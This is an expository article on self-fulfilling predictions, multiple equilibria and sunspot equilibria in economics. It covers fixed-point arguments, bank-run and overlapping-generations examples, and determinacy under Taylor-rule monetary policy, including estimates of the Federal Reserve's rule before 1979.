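# Multiple Equilibria, Sunspots and Learning in Models Where Beliefs Shape Outcomes

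## How can a prediction about people make itself come true?

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on their belief. The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent and could quickly turn a large part of its assets into cash, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens more depositors, and after two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

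A prediction can also make itself false by changing how people behave, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, the economist Ludwig von Mises gave the example of a boom that is predicted in May to last until December. People who hear the prediction try to sell before December, and the boom ends early.

Sometimes several incompatible predictions about the same people would each come true if people believed them. At some banks, for example, believing a forecast of calm might produce calm, while believing a forecast of a run would produce a run. Economists call this multiple equilibria, where an equilibrium is a state in which people's expectations match what they go on to do. The bank's loans, cash and customers' needs may be exactly the same in both equilibria. These are part of the fundamentals, which include preferences, technology, endowments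 and policy but not beliefs. Economists have written extensively about what determines the outcome when the fundamentals do not.

### The doubt about social prediction

In a 1928 work on economic forecasting, the economist Oskar Morgenstern questioned whether anyone could publish a correct forecast about people at all. He used the example of Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train to Dover. If Moriarty expects this and waits at Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on to Dover, and the reasoning continues without end. A forecaster who publishes faces the same regress, because people react to the forecast, the forecaster corrects it for their reaction, and they then react to the corrected forecast. Morgenstern drew pessimistic conclusions for economics. The philosopher Karl Popper later called the influence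 of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the legend in which people act on an oracle's warning and so bring about what they feared.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that a false theory can pass a test because people believed its prediction, and a correct theory can fail because people acted against its prediction.

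### The fixed-point reply

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and the political scientist Herbert Simon, in an article of the same year on published election forecasts, used the same mathematics to address the doubt that a public prediction can be right once people react to it. Suppose a forecaster announces the number p and the outcome is then g(p), where g is called the reaction map. A private prediction only has to match what would happen anyway. A public prediction has to be right after people have reacted to it, so p must satisfy g(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of g, and in this setting it can be called a self-confirming prediction.

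In an invented election of the kind Simon had in mind, a candidate is heading for 55% of the vote. She loses a fifth of a point for every point above 50% that a pollster predicts for her, because some voters rally to the underdog. If the pollster publishes 55%, she gets 54%. If the pollster publishes 54%, she gets 54.2%. A prediction of 54⅙% comes true exactly, and a pollster who knows how voters react can calculate that number and publish it.

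A self-confirming prediction must exist whenever the function g from forecasts to outcomes is continuous and forecasts and outcomes both lie in the same closed interval, such as the shares from 0 to 1. On a graph of g, the outcome equals the forecast along the diagonal. Since g(0) is at least 0, the curve starts on or above the diagonal, and since g(1) is at most 1, it ends on or below it. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-confirming. This is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in one dimension. The full theorem also covers forecasts made up of many numbers, such as a list of prices. It guarantees that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region into itself has at least one fixed point.

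The theorem establishes only that at least one forecast would come true if announced. It gives no way to find that forecast and doesn't imply that repeated corrections will reach it. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck took it to mean that if the sequence of corrected forecasts converges, the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting mistake. For example, suppose drivers choose between two roads, and when the radio forecasts that a share p will take road A, a share 1 − p takes it. If the station forecasts 80%, 20% take road A, and if it then corrects its forecast to 20%, 80% do. The corrections swing back and forth forever, although a forecast of 50% would have come true at the first attempt. Palacio-Vera finds the same endless swing in a model of people who do the opposite of what they expect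 from others, provided that they correct their expectations by the whole of the last error. If they correct by only part of it, the swings die away.

The theorem's practical value depends on what the forecaster can know. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster needs to know the entire reaction map, including how far people will believe the announcement, and that each degree of belief gives a different self-confirming number. A correct public prediction may therefore exist without anyone ever finding it. In one of his examples, a forecaster announces 7/8 while knowing that the outcome will be half of whatever he announces. The outcome is 7/16, which matches his private forecast but not his announcement.

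The continuity assumption has also been criticized. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John D. Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot be applied to discrete things such as choices, and a vote is a choice. He is plainly right about a single voter who always does the opposite of what is forecast, since any forecast of her vote will be wrong. The objection seems weaker for a large electorate. If 10,000 voters differ in how easily a forecast moves them, the result changes in steps of a hundredth of a percentage point, and a forecast can come within a step or two of the actual result. But the objection applies again if all the voters switch at the same forecast. If all 10,000 desert any candidate who is forecast to win half the vote or more, and otherwise all support her, the curve jumps over the diagonal and every possible forecast is wrong by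 at least 50 points.

Much of the argument therefore depends on the assumption that people differ and react by degrees, which is a claim about society. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), a philosophical attack on Simon, similarly argues that the main burden of his proof is not mathematical. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different gap. In a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

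### A bank with three correct forecasts

Where self-confirming predictions do exist, there may be too many of them. Let p be the share of a bank's depositors whom everyone expects to withdraw their money, and suppose that the share who then do so is

g(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.4)(p − 0.9).

The formula is invented for easy arithmetic, but it has a sensible interpretation. Palacio-Vera describes each depositor as having a critical value, a level of expected withdrawals beyond which she withdraws too. Then g(p) is the share of depositors whose critical values are no higher than p. Since g(0) = 0.036, 3.6% withdraw whatever they expect, perhaps because they need the money for rent. Since g(1) = 0.946, 5.4% never withdraw. The slope of g is 0.51 + 2.8p − 3p², which is at least 0.31 for p between 0 and 1, so withdrawals always rise with expected withdrawals. The map is continuous and its values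 stay between 0 and 1, as Brouwer's theorem requires.

The product in the formula is zero only at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so these are the self-confirming predictions. If people expect 10% of depositors to withdraw, 10% do, and the same is true of 40% and 90%.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the share of depositors who will withdraw, counts the withdrawals, and publishes that count as the next forecast, repeating this with the bank opening afresh each time with the same depositors. If the first forecast is 30%, the first count is 28.8% and the second is 27.5%. The eighth count is the first below 20%, and later counts keep falling towards 10%. If the first forecast is 50%, the counts are 51.6%, 53.5%, 55.6% and so on up to 90%.

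The signs of the three brackets show that this always happens. Between 0.1 and 0.4 their product is positive, so g(p) is less than p. Because g is increasing, g(p) is also greater than g(0.1), which is 0.1. Each correction therefore lowers the forecast but keeps it above 0.1. The sequence can settle only at a fixed point, and 0.1 is the only one it can reach. By the same reasoning, forecasts that start below 0.1 rise to 0.1, and those that start above 0.4 end at 0.9.

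Near each self-fulfilling forecast, the slope of g determines whether errors shrink or grow with each correction. At 0.1 the slope is 0.76, so a forecast that is one point off is only about three quarters of a point off after the next correction. At 0.9 the slope is 0.60, so errors shrink faster. At 0.4 it is 1.15, so errors grow by about 15% a round. A public forecast of 40% would therefore be correct, but a forecaster who works by correction will never reach it except by starting there.

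The claim "fewer than 20% of depositors will withdraw" is true if people expect 10% to withdraw and false if they expect 90%. The bank's assets, its contracts and each depositor's critical value are the same in both cases, so no audit of the bank could determine whether the claim is true.

This does not quite fit Merton's definition, which requires the prophecy to be false at the outset. The 90% forecast is not false then, because until people have formed expectations, there is no fact about withdrawals for it to contradict. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, met a similar difficulty and preferred "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the causation and think that their belief merely reflected the facts. He therefore excludes driving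 on the left in Britain, since drivers there know they do it because everyone else does. Self-confirming predictions need no such misunderstanding. A depositor could know the formula for g, understand exactly why the run is happening, and still be right to join it.

### Rational expectations

In 1961 the economist John Muth extended this fixed-point idea from published forecasts to the expectations that people in a market form. His hypothesis of rational expectations is that people use the information available to them and make no systematic errors, so their forecasts agree on average with what the economist's model implies. For example, farmers decide in spring how much to plant based on the price they expect in autumn. A high expected price leads to a large crop, which lowers the actual price. Suppose the price is 9 minus half the expected price, plus or minus the effect of the weather.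 If farmers expect 8, the price averages 5, and if they expect 5, it averages 6.5. Only an expectation of 6 is right on average, so 6 is the rational expectation.

Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent applied the hypothesis to macroeconomics in the 1970s and 1980s. In their models, people forecast the probabilities of different prices, wages, output levels and whatever else they care about. In a rational expectations equilibrium, these forecasts match the probabilities that the forecasts themselves bring about. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, a paper on machine predictors, Heitzig (2026) treats the correct public prediction of 1954 and Muth's rational expectation as the same fixed point, and says the problem with it is "not existence but multiplicity".

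The farmers' market avoids that problem because its reaction map slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once. Any map whose slope stays below 1 has this property, since g(p) − p then falls steadily as p rises. Several crossings require a stretch where raising the forecast by one point raises the outcome by more than one point, as happens around 0.4 at the bank. The natural place to look for such a stretch is where people do better by doing what others do. Palacio-Vera models a limiting case, a population made up entirely of "trackers" who copy what they expect others to do. They respond one for one, so the whole curve lies along the diagonal and any forecast comes true if people fully believe it. The bank's depositors are also trackers, apart from the few who always or never withdraw, but under the formula above they don't respond one for one, and only three forecasts can come true.

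A model with three fixed points gives an economist three predictions instead of one, and the obvious ways of combining them into a single answer fail. The average of 10% and 90% is 50%, which is not a correct forecast for the bank, and repeated correction moves it up to 90%. A range from 10% to 90% will contain the outcome but is too wide to be of much use.

The effect of a change in fundamentals also becomes ambiguous. Suppose bad news makes an extra 1.5% of depositors withdraw, whatever withdrawal rate they expect. If withdrawals were at 90%, they rise to about 93%. If they were at 10%, the low and middle fixed points disappear, and repeated correction takes withdrawals up to the same 93%. The same news adds 3 points in one case and 83 in the other, so predicting its effect requires knowing what depositors believed beforehand.

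To get a definite prediction, the economist has to add something that the fundamentals do not contain, a step called equilibrium selection. The addition may be history, an official announcement, or an account of how people learn. The best-known learning account is E-stability, which tests whether gradually adjusting beliefs return to an equilibrium after a small disturbance. The addition may also be a signal that everybody happens to watch, even if it carries no information about the bank.

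## How can a signal that means nothing move an economy?

Suppose someone tosses a coin outside the bank each morning, and all the depositors expect 90% of them to withdraw after heads and 10% after tails. Both forecasts are self-confirming, so withdrawals match them. The coin has no connection with the bank's loans or cash, but anyone who kept records would find that it predicts withdrawals perfectly, and a depositor who ignored it would forecast badly.

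Economists call a signal like this a sunspot. It is random and unrelated to fundamentals, and it affects outcomes only because people expect it to. A sunspot equilibrium is a rational expectations equilibrium in which outcomes vary with such a signal. Before the toss, the correct forecast at the bank is equal chances of 90% and 10%. The coin could be loaded to any odds, or replaced by a die that sometimes leads everyone to expect 40%, so a bank with three self-confirming predictions has infinitely many sunspot equilibria.

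The name "sunspot" is a joke at the expense of the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who tried to explain business cycles by the cycle of dark spots on the sun. David Cass and Karl Shell, working at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1970s, borrowed the word for signals that have no effect on harvests or any other fundamental. Shell (2007), in *Sunspot Equilibrium*, accepts that real sunspots may affect crops a little. He cites a 1992 result by Manuelli and Peck that a sunspot equilibrium can be the limit of ordinary equilibria as a signal's effect on fundamentals shrinks to zero, so a signal with a very small effect may still move an economy a great deal. In his 2015 slides, also called *Sunspot Equilibrium*, Shell called the joke a "totally unfair spoof" and the name "too cute for central banks".

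### Sunspots that do more than pick an equilibrium

The coin at the bank only determines which of several predictions comes true, and each could come true without it. Costas Azariadis showed in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (1981) that a sunspot can also produce outcomes that occur in no equilibrium without one. In his overlapping-generations economy, people live for two periods. They work when young, sell what they produce for money, and spend the money when old on what the next generation produces. If the amount of money is fixed and the old spend all of it, prices are lower when output is higher.

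Young people have to forecast what their money will buy when they are old. Azariadis considered cases in which those who expect prices to rise work harder, because their savings will buy less and they don't want to be poor.

Some invented numbers show how this can produce swings. Let each unit of work cost the worker one unit of satisfaction, and let an extra unit of goods in old age be worth 9^(1 − c) to someone who already consumes c. The extra unit is then worth 1 at c = 1, and it is worth 3 at c = 0.5. If output per young person is n today and n′ tomorrow, the money from selling one unit today buys n′/n units tomorrow, and each old person consumes n′. The young work until the last unit is just worth its cost, which gives

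n = G(n′), where G(n′) = n′ × 9^(1 − n′).

If tomorrow's output is uncertain, n equals the expected value of G(n′).

Since G(1) = 1, output can stay at 1 forever. In the only other constant equilibrium, nobody accepts money or works for it. Output can also alternate forever between 0.5 and 1.5, because G(0.5) = 1.5 and G(1.5) = 0.5.

Now suppose the town square has a lamp that is either red or blue, and people expect output of 1.25 when it is red and 0.75 when it is blue. To produce 1.25 under the red lamp, the young must expect G(n′) to average 1.25. G is about 1.30 at the blue output and 0.72 at the red output, so they must think there is a 91.5% chance that the lamp will turn blue. By the same arithmetic, producing 0.75 under the blue lamp requires a 95.1% chance that it will turn red. If the lamp does change colour with these probabilities, everyone's forecasts are correct and output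 fluctuates randomly forever.

The swings in output depend partly on the workers' uncertainty about the lamp, so they are not a lottery over equilibria that exist without it. In an economy with no uncertainty, output of 1.25 today could be followed only by an output n′ for which G(n′) = 1.25, and neither 0.75 nor 1.25 qualifies. The odds of the lamp's next colour must also depend on its current colour, a condition the coin at the bank did not have to meet. If a fresh coin toss set the colour each period, the young would have the same expectations under both colours and would work the same amount.

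*Sunspots and Cycles* (1986), by Azariadis and Roger Guesnerie, showed that in a simple economy of this type, sunspot equilibria with two states exist exactly when output can also follow a regular two-period cycle without any signal. The cycle between 0.5 and 1.5 is the extreme case in which the lamp changes colour every period. Shell's rough explanation is that if people's expectations can depend on a sunspot, they can equally well depend on the date.

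### When sunspots cannot matter

Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, proved that sunspots have no effect under some demanding conditions. Everyone must dislike risk and agree on the probability of each signal. Markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade promises to deliver any good under any outcome of the signal, such as "one loaf, but only if the coin lands heads". Everyone must also be able to trade in those markets before the signal appears.

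The proof averages what each person consumes after heads and after tails. Suppose the coin is fair and that in some equilibrium Ann gets six loaves after heads and two after tails, while Bob gets two after heads and six after tails. The coin does not affect the harvest, so there are eight loaves either way, and each of them could have four whatever happens. Both would prefer that, since they dislike risk. But by a standard theorem, no feasible change can make everyone better off in an equilibrium with complete markets, so the original allocation was not an equilibrium. The general proof takes the same average for any number of people and goods, weighting each person's two bundles by their probabilities.

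The result holds even if the economy has several equilibria without the coin. If everyone could insure against the toss beforehand, the coin could not switch the economy between those equilibria. The theorem does not apply to the bank in the running example because the bank's formula includes no way for depositors to buy such insurance.

The proof uses each condition. If Ann thinks heads is more likely than Bob does, they will bet with each other, and their consumption will depend on the coin. The averaging also requires convexity, which means roughly that a mixture of two possible plans is also possible and that people like mixtures. Convexity fails if a job must be done for a full day or not at all, because two people cannot each do half of it. Shell and Randall Wright found that in economies with such indivisible goods, sunspots often make people better off than any arrangement without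 randomness could. For example, a lottery can decide who works, with both winners and losers paid.

Cass and Shell focused on the condition that everyone can trade before the sunspot appears, since nobody can insure against an event that happened before they were born. Their economy has an early generation, which can trade claims on the sunspot in advance, and a late generation, which is born after it appears. If nobody can trade such claims, sunspots can matter if and only if the economy has at least two equilibria without them, as in the bank example. The same condition applies when there is one early and one late consumer.

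Cass and Shell constructed an economy with two early consumers and one late one that has a single equilibrium without sunspots and at least one more with them. The early consumers trade claims that leave one of them with more to spend if sunspots appear and the other with more if they don't. This shifts demand, so prices differ between the two cases, and that difference makes the trade worthwhile. Sunspots can therefore matter even in an economy that doesn't have several ordinary equilibria.

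Breaking the theorem's other conditions can have the same effect. Shell reports that an infinite future is enough by itself, even if people could insure against events before their birth, and that economies with imperfect competition are especially prone to sunspots. But breaking a condition does not always have this effect. *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (Maskin and Tirole, 1987) found that in one simple economy with a finite horizon, a meaningless signal leads to new outcomes only if people observe it differently.

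A natural objection is that if sunspots caused large swings, someone would make money by selling insurance against them, which would end the swings. Azariadis replied that there are too many possible signals to insure against, so people could always move on to another. Woodford (1987), in *Three Questions about Sunspot Equilibria as an Explanation of Economic Fluctuations*, was not convinced, because a financial firm would also notice any signal prominent enough for a whole population to respond to.

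Woodford's own reply seems stronger. In Azariadis's economy, ending the swings would take insurance against being born at a bad time, which no firm can sell because its customers have already been born. If people can trade claims only after birth, all of Azariadis's sunspot equilibria survive. The argument doesn't depend on births, either. Woodford describes an economy of people who live forever but must pay for goods with cash they already hold. Sunspot equilibria exist there too, even when people can trade claims on every future signal.

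Whether governments should try to prevent such swings depends on how one counts people who are not yet born. Before the lamp's colour is known, a planner could say that such a person has some chance of a good life and some chance of a poor one, and would be better off with the average of the two. By this standard, sunspot equilibria are inefficient. Cass and Shell also consider treating the person born under sunspots and the person born without them as two different people. Someone who received little would probably not be consoled to hear that he would have received plenty under the other signal. On this view, sunspot equilibria are efficient, because no change would help one person without hurting another.

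### The one-equation model

A single equation shows when self-fulfilling swings are possible. Let x(t) be the distance of some quantity, such as output, from its normal level in period t, and suppose that

x(t) = b × E[x(t+1)],

where E[x(t+1)] is the forecast that people make in period t, using everything they then know. The number b measures how strongly the present responds to the expected future. For small swings, the economy with the lamp roughly follows this equation with b = −1.2, which is the slope of G at its steady level.

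Call the forecast error e(t+1), so that x(t+1) = E[x(t+1)] + e(t+1). Under rational expectations the error averages zero whatever has happened so far, since otherwise people could improve their forecasts. The equation says that E[x(t+1)] = x(t)/b, and therefore

x(t+1) = x(t)/b + e(t+1).

Taking the forecast of both sides shows that any process of this form also satisfies the original equation, so the formula gives every solution. The errors can come from any unpredictable signal that people watch.

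If b is between −1 and 1, dividing by b moves x further from zero. With b = 0.5, a value of 1 today requires people to expect 2 tomorrow, 4 the day after and so on without limit. The only solution that stays within fixed bounds is x = 0 in every period, with no noise. Economists usually discard the exploding solutions because output, for example, cannot grow without limit relative to its normal level. They call a model determinate if it has exactly one bounded solution near its steady state.

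If b is above 1 or below −1, dividing by b moves x closer to zero. With b = 2, a value of 1 today requires people to expect 0.5 tomorrow and 0.25 the day after. Optimism can therefore justify itself and then fade, and a new wave can start at any time. In this example, if x starts between −2 and 2 and the errors always lie between −1 and 1, x stays between −2 and 2 forever. Every such sequence of errors gives another bounded equilibrium, so the model is indeterminate. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies and the Business Cycle* (Farmer and Woodford, 1997) uses a similar idea in an overlapping-generations economy, constructing steady random fluctuations by randomizing over paths that would each be an equilibrium on its own.

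The simplest sunspots have two states. Suppose x is +1 or −1 depending on a public signal, and that the signal keeps its state from one period to the next with probability q. When x is +1, people expect q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 for the next period, so the equation requires 1 = b(2q − 1). Starting from −1 gives the same condition, which is

2q − 1 = 1/b.

If b = 2, q must be 0.75, so good times tend to continue. If b = −2, q must be 0.25, so they usually reverse. If b is between −1 and 1, no probability works, because 1/b is then larger than 1 or smaller than −1. The condition does not fix the size of the swings, so ±5 works as well as ±1.

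In *Expectational Stability of Resonant Frequency Sunspot Equilibria*, Evans and Honkapohja (2001) give the condition for a two-state signal that is more likely to persist in one state than in the other. The probabilities of staying in each state must add up to 1 + 1/b. If b = 2, for example, the signal could have a 90% chance of staying in its good state each period and a 60% chance of staying in its bad one. The economy is then four times as far from normal in the bad state as in the good one, so it has long periods slightly above normal and short, deep slumps. Evans and Honkapohja call this the "resonant frequency" condition because only signals with exactly the right persistence can generate such swings. They also find that people can learn to follow these two-state signals only if b is below −1.

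Critics doubt that a signal would happen to have exactly the right persistence. With b = 2 and q = 0.9, people who expected swings of ±1 would see swings of ±1.6. But the persistence has to be exact largely because the equation is a straight line. In the economy with the lamp, the two probabilities of keeping a colour must add up to about 16.5% for tiny swings, 13.4% for swings between 0.75 and 1.25, and zero for the regular cycle. A range of lamps can therefore drive the economy, each producing a different size of swing. Evans and McGough (2019), in *Stable near-rational sunspot equilibria*, found that sunspot equilibria also exist quite generally in models with curved equations if people forecast with the best straight-line rule instead of the exact one.

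Whether sunspots can move a real economy depends mainly on how strongly expectations affect outcomes. Sunspots have no effect in the standard business-cycle model of the 1980s, because its equilibrium is the plan that a single household living forever would choose. In 1994 Jess Benhabib and Roger Farmer added increasing returns, so that each firm becomes more productive when the others expand, and the model became indeterminate. Farmer and Jang-Ting Guo then matched the main statistical features of business cycles using sunspots as the only shocks. This shows that sunspots could produce such cycles, but not that they produced the ones in the data. The early models needed larger increasing returns than seemed reasonable, and Shell credits Yi Wen with a 1998 version that works with smaller ones. *Sentiments and Aggregate Demand Fluctuations* (Benhabib, Wang and Wen, 2012) obtains self-fulfilling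 swings in another way, from firms that must decide how much to produce without knowing demand.

Policy can also change how strongly expectations affect the economy. In Woodford's cash economy, slower money growth makes today's economy respond more to expected future prices. Among equilibria without sunspots, the slowest possible money growth is best. But below a critical rate, sunspot equilibria can appear, and people may be worse off in them than with faster money growth and no swings. Central banks that set interest rates face a similar problem.

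## Can an interest-rate rule leave only one equilibrium?

Most central banks steer the economy by setting a short-term interest rate. In 1975 Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace pointed out that many paths of inflation may be consistent with the same path of interest rates, and each can come true if people expect it. The usual remedy is a rule that raises the interest rate when inflation rises. Whether the rule leaves only one equilibrium depends on how strongly the rate responds.

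### The New Keynesian model

Economists usually study this question in the New Keynesian model, in which households plan their spending ahead and firms can change their prices only occasionally. Let x(t) be the output gap, or how far output in quarter t is from its normal level. Let π(t) be inflation and i(t) the interest rate, both per quarter and measured in percentage points from their normal levels.

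The first equation describes demand:

x(t) = E[x(t+1)] − s × (i(t) − E[π(t+1)]).

The bracket is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Households spend more today if they expect good times tomorrow, and less if a high real interest rate makes saving attractive. The number s measures how strongly spending reacts to the real interest rate.

The second equation describes how firms set prices:

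π(t) = d × E[π(t+1)] + k × x(t).

A firm that may be unable to change its price for several quarters raises it now if it expects other prices to rise. The discount factor d, slightly below 1, is the weight on the next quarter. The slope k measures how much inflation rises when output is above normal.

The third equation is the central bank's rule:

i(t) = fp × π(t) + fx × x(t).

In 1993 John Taylor proposed coefficients of 1.5 on inflation and 0.5 on output, which fitted US policy from 1987 to 1992 fairly well. He used annual rates. With quarterly rates, the coefficient on output becomes 0.125 and the one on inflation stays at 1.5.

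Fuller versions of the model add random shocks to all three equations, but the shocks do not affect the number of equilibria. Without shocks, output, inflation and the interest rate can always stay at their normal levels, so at least one equilibrium exists.

### Counting the unstable roots

As in the one-equation model, rearranging the equations gives next quarter's expected values in terms of this quarter's. The price equation gives expected inflation as (π(t) − k × x(t))/d. Substituting this and the rule into the demand equation gives expected output. The resulting pair of equations has two roots, the factors by which deviations from normal are expected to grow or shrink each quarter. A root larger than 1 in size is unstable, because deviations that follow it are expected to grow without limit.

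Past values don't determine output or inflation in this model, so both can jump when expectations change. In 1980 Olivier Blanchard and Charles Kahn showed that a linear model of this kind normally has exactly one bounded solution when it has as many unstable roots as variables that are free to jump. Each unstable root fixes the value of one combination of the jumping variables, because any other value would lead to an explosive path. Two unstable roots therefore fix both output and inflation. One unstable root fixes only their ratio, so a burst of any size can occur. With more unstable roots than jumping variables, there is normally no bounded solution.

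If the rule also depends on last quarter's interest rate, as estimated rules usually do, the model has a third root. Because that rate is already set, the model is determinate if two roots are unstable and one is stable.

For the simple rule, the roots are the values of r that solve r² − Tr + D = 0, where

T = 1 + 1/d + s × fx + s × k/d, and D = (1 + s × fx + s × k × fp)/d.

D is the product of the roots, and it is greater than 1, so at least one root is unstable. The other depends on the value of r² − Tr + D at r = 1, which is

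(s/d) × [k(fp − 1) + (1 − d)fx].

If this is negative, the curve is above zero at r = 0, below zero at r = 1 and above zero again further on. One root must then lie between 0 and 1, and the model is indeterminate. If it is positive, the roots are either complex or on the same side of 1. Since their product is greater than 1, both are unstable. The model is therefore determinate when

k(fp − 1) + (1 − d)fx > 0.

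With d = 0.99, k = 0.3, fx = 0.125 and fp = 1.5, the left side is 0.15 + 0.00125 = 0.15125, so the model is determinate. If fp is 0.8 instead, the left side is −0.06 + 0.00125 = −0.05875, so the model is indeterminate. The response to output has little effect here, lowering the value that fp must exceed only from 1 to about 0.996. If the bank fixes the interest rate whatever happens, fp and fx are both zero and the left side is −k, which is always negative, so the model is indeterminate.

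### Why a weak response lets inflation fulfil itself

The condition holds exactly when the rule raises the interest rate by more than one point for each lasting one-point rise in inflation, so that the real interest rate rises too. Economists call the recommendation that central banks do this the Taylor principle. If inflation rose by one point forever, output would be (1 − d)/k points higher under the price equation, or a thirtieth of a point with these numbers. The rule would then raise the interest rate by fp + fx(1 − d)/k points, and the condition requires this to be more than one point.

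If a central bank breaks the principle, a groundless fear of inflation can come true. Let s = 1 and fp = 0.8, which gives roots of 1.55 and 0.89. Suppose that after a sunspot everyone expects inflation to be 0.89 points above target next quarter and output to be 0.35 points above normal. If inflation is 1 point above target today and output is 0.39 points above normal, the rule raises the interest rate by 0.85 points. That is less than expected inflation, so the real interest rate falls by 0.04 points. Output is then 0.35 + 0.04 = 0.39 points above normal, and inflation is 0.99 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0.39 = 1 point above target. These outcomes are consistent with the forecast, and both deviations then shrink by 11% a quarter.

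With fp = 1.5, the same inflation and output would raise the interest rate by 1.55 points, well above expected inflation. Households would spend that much only if they expected output to be 1.05 above normal next quarter, 1.93 the quarter after and 3.05 after that. Both roots are now complex numbers of size 1.26, so the path would swing more and more widely.

A central bank can also respond too strongly if its rule uses expected inflation instead of current inflation. Inflation then swings above and below its target, and these swings can be self-fulfilling. With the numbers above, this requires a coefficient above about 15, which is far above any estimate.

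The argument rules out ever-growing swings because it keeps only bounded solutions. *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods* (Okano, 2026) therefore treats the Blanchard–Kahn count as a rule for selecting an equilibrium, not as proof that no others exist. When solver software reports a "unique stable solution", it has already discarded the explosive ones. *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules* (Cochrane, 2011) objects that nothing in economics rules out explosive inflation. *Equilibrium Selection, Observability and Backward-stable Solutions* (Evans and McGough, 2018) replies that people who learn from data would not end up on such a path.

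### Was US policy indeterminate before 1979?

*Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, by Clarida, Galí and Gertler (2000), estimates the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate rule before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, following a period of high and unstable inflation. In their rule, the Fed's target interest rate depends on the inflation it expects over the coming year and on the output gap, and the Fed moves only part of the way towards the target each quarter. Since the Fed's expectations are not directly observable, they used the inflation that actually followed and corrected for the difference with instrumental variables based on information available when the Fed made its decision.

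They estimated that between 1960 and mid-1979 the Fed raised its target interest rate by 0.83 points for each extra point of expected inflation, with a standard error of 0.07. From then until 1996, it raised the target by 2.15 points, with a standard error of 0.40. The early estimate is more than two standard errors below 1, and the later one is almost three above it. According to *Sound Monetary Policy Supports a Healthy Economy* (1998), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the work, people who expected inflation to rise under the early rule could rightly expect the Fed to let real interest rates fall.

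The estimates show that the early rule would have permitted self-fulfilling inflation in the New Keynesian model, but not that any occurred. Whether the model is determinate also depends on all its parameters, not just those in the central bank's rule. Lubik and Schorfheide (2004), in *Testing for Indeterminacy*, therefore estimated the whole model from data on output, inflation and interest rates.

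Earlier estimates of whole models had excluded parameter values that gave more than one equilibrium, but Lubik and Schorfheide included them. In a determinate model, which has only one equilibrium, shocks to demand, costs and policy completely determine people's forecast errors. In an indeterminate model, the errors can respond to these shocks in many ways and can also contain a sunspot, so Lubik and Schorfheide added parameters for the responses and the sunspot. They began with a probability of about 53% that the model was determinate, then revised it according to how well each set of parameters fitted the data.

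For the period before Volcker, the estimated probability of indeterminacy was almost 100%, with odds of several hundred thousand to one. For the period after 1982, the estimated probability of determinacy was about 98%. When the later period also included 1979 to 1982, when the Fed brought inflation down sharply, the result was unclear. The probability of determinacy then ranged from 38% to 69%, depending on the initial assumptions about the extra parameters.

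Even if the equilibrium was almost certainly indeterminate in the 1970s, sunspots did not necessarily cause that decade's inflation. Lubik and Schorfheide found that two accounts fitted the early data about equally well. In the first, there were no sunspots, but indeterminacy changed how the economy responded to ordinary shocks. In the second, the economy responded to those shocks much as a determinate one would, and sunspots added large swings in inflation and interest rates but had little effect on output. The data slightly favoured the first account, by odds of about three to one.

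A more serious weakness is that the test identifies indeterminacy mainly from persistence in the data. In Lubik and Schorfheide's one-equation example, a determinate economy responds to each shock for only one period, while an indeterminate one usually keeps responding for many. But real economies may be persistent for other reasons, such as consumers' habits or firms that base their prices on past inflation. A researcher whose model omits these could mistake the persistence they cause for indeterminacy. Lubik and Schorfheide checked this by adding both features to a determinate version of the model, and the simple indeterminate model still fitted the early data better. But they accept that their result depends on the model. In some models with investment, a rule that breaks the Taylor principle still leaves a single equilibrium.

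In the same example, an indeterminate economy can also be mistaken for a determinate one, because one of its equilibria has no persistence and produces exactly the same data. A calm period may therefore mean that policy ruled out the other equilibria, or that they were possible and people happened not to expect them.

The Fed's rule is also hardest to estimate when it works well. If the Fed keeps inflation close to target, expected inflation barely moves, so there is little evidence of how the Fed would respond if it moved more. Mavroeidis (2007) re-estimated the rule with methods that remain valid in this situation. Policy before 1979 still appeared too weak, but the range of plausible responses after 1979 was too wide to tell whether policy was strong enough, as one would expect if it had in fact been strong.

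Other explanations of the 1970s do not rely on indeterminacy. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha attributed most of the difference between the two periods to the size of the shocks. Athanasios Orphanides argued that the Fed kept policy too loose because it overestimated how much the economy could produce.

### The second steady state

Even if the Taylor principle holds, the equilibrium is unique only among paths that stay close to the inflation target. Further away, the rule is constrained because interest rates cannot fall much below zero, since people would rather hold cash than pay to lend.

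Suppose savers require a real return of 2% a year and the central bank aims for 2% inflation, so the normal interest rate is 4%. The bank raises the rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation above the target and lowers it by 1.5 points for each point below, but it stops at zero. In a steady state, the interest rate must equal the real return plus inflation, and two steady states meet this condition. In one, inflation is 2% and the interest rate is 4%. In the other, inflation is −2% and the bank holds the interest rate at zero because the rule calls for a negative rate, while falling prices provide the 2% real return.

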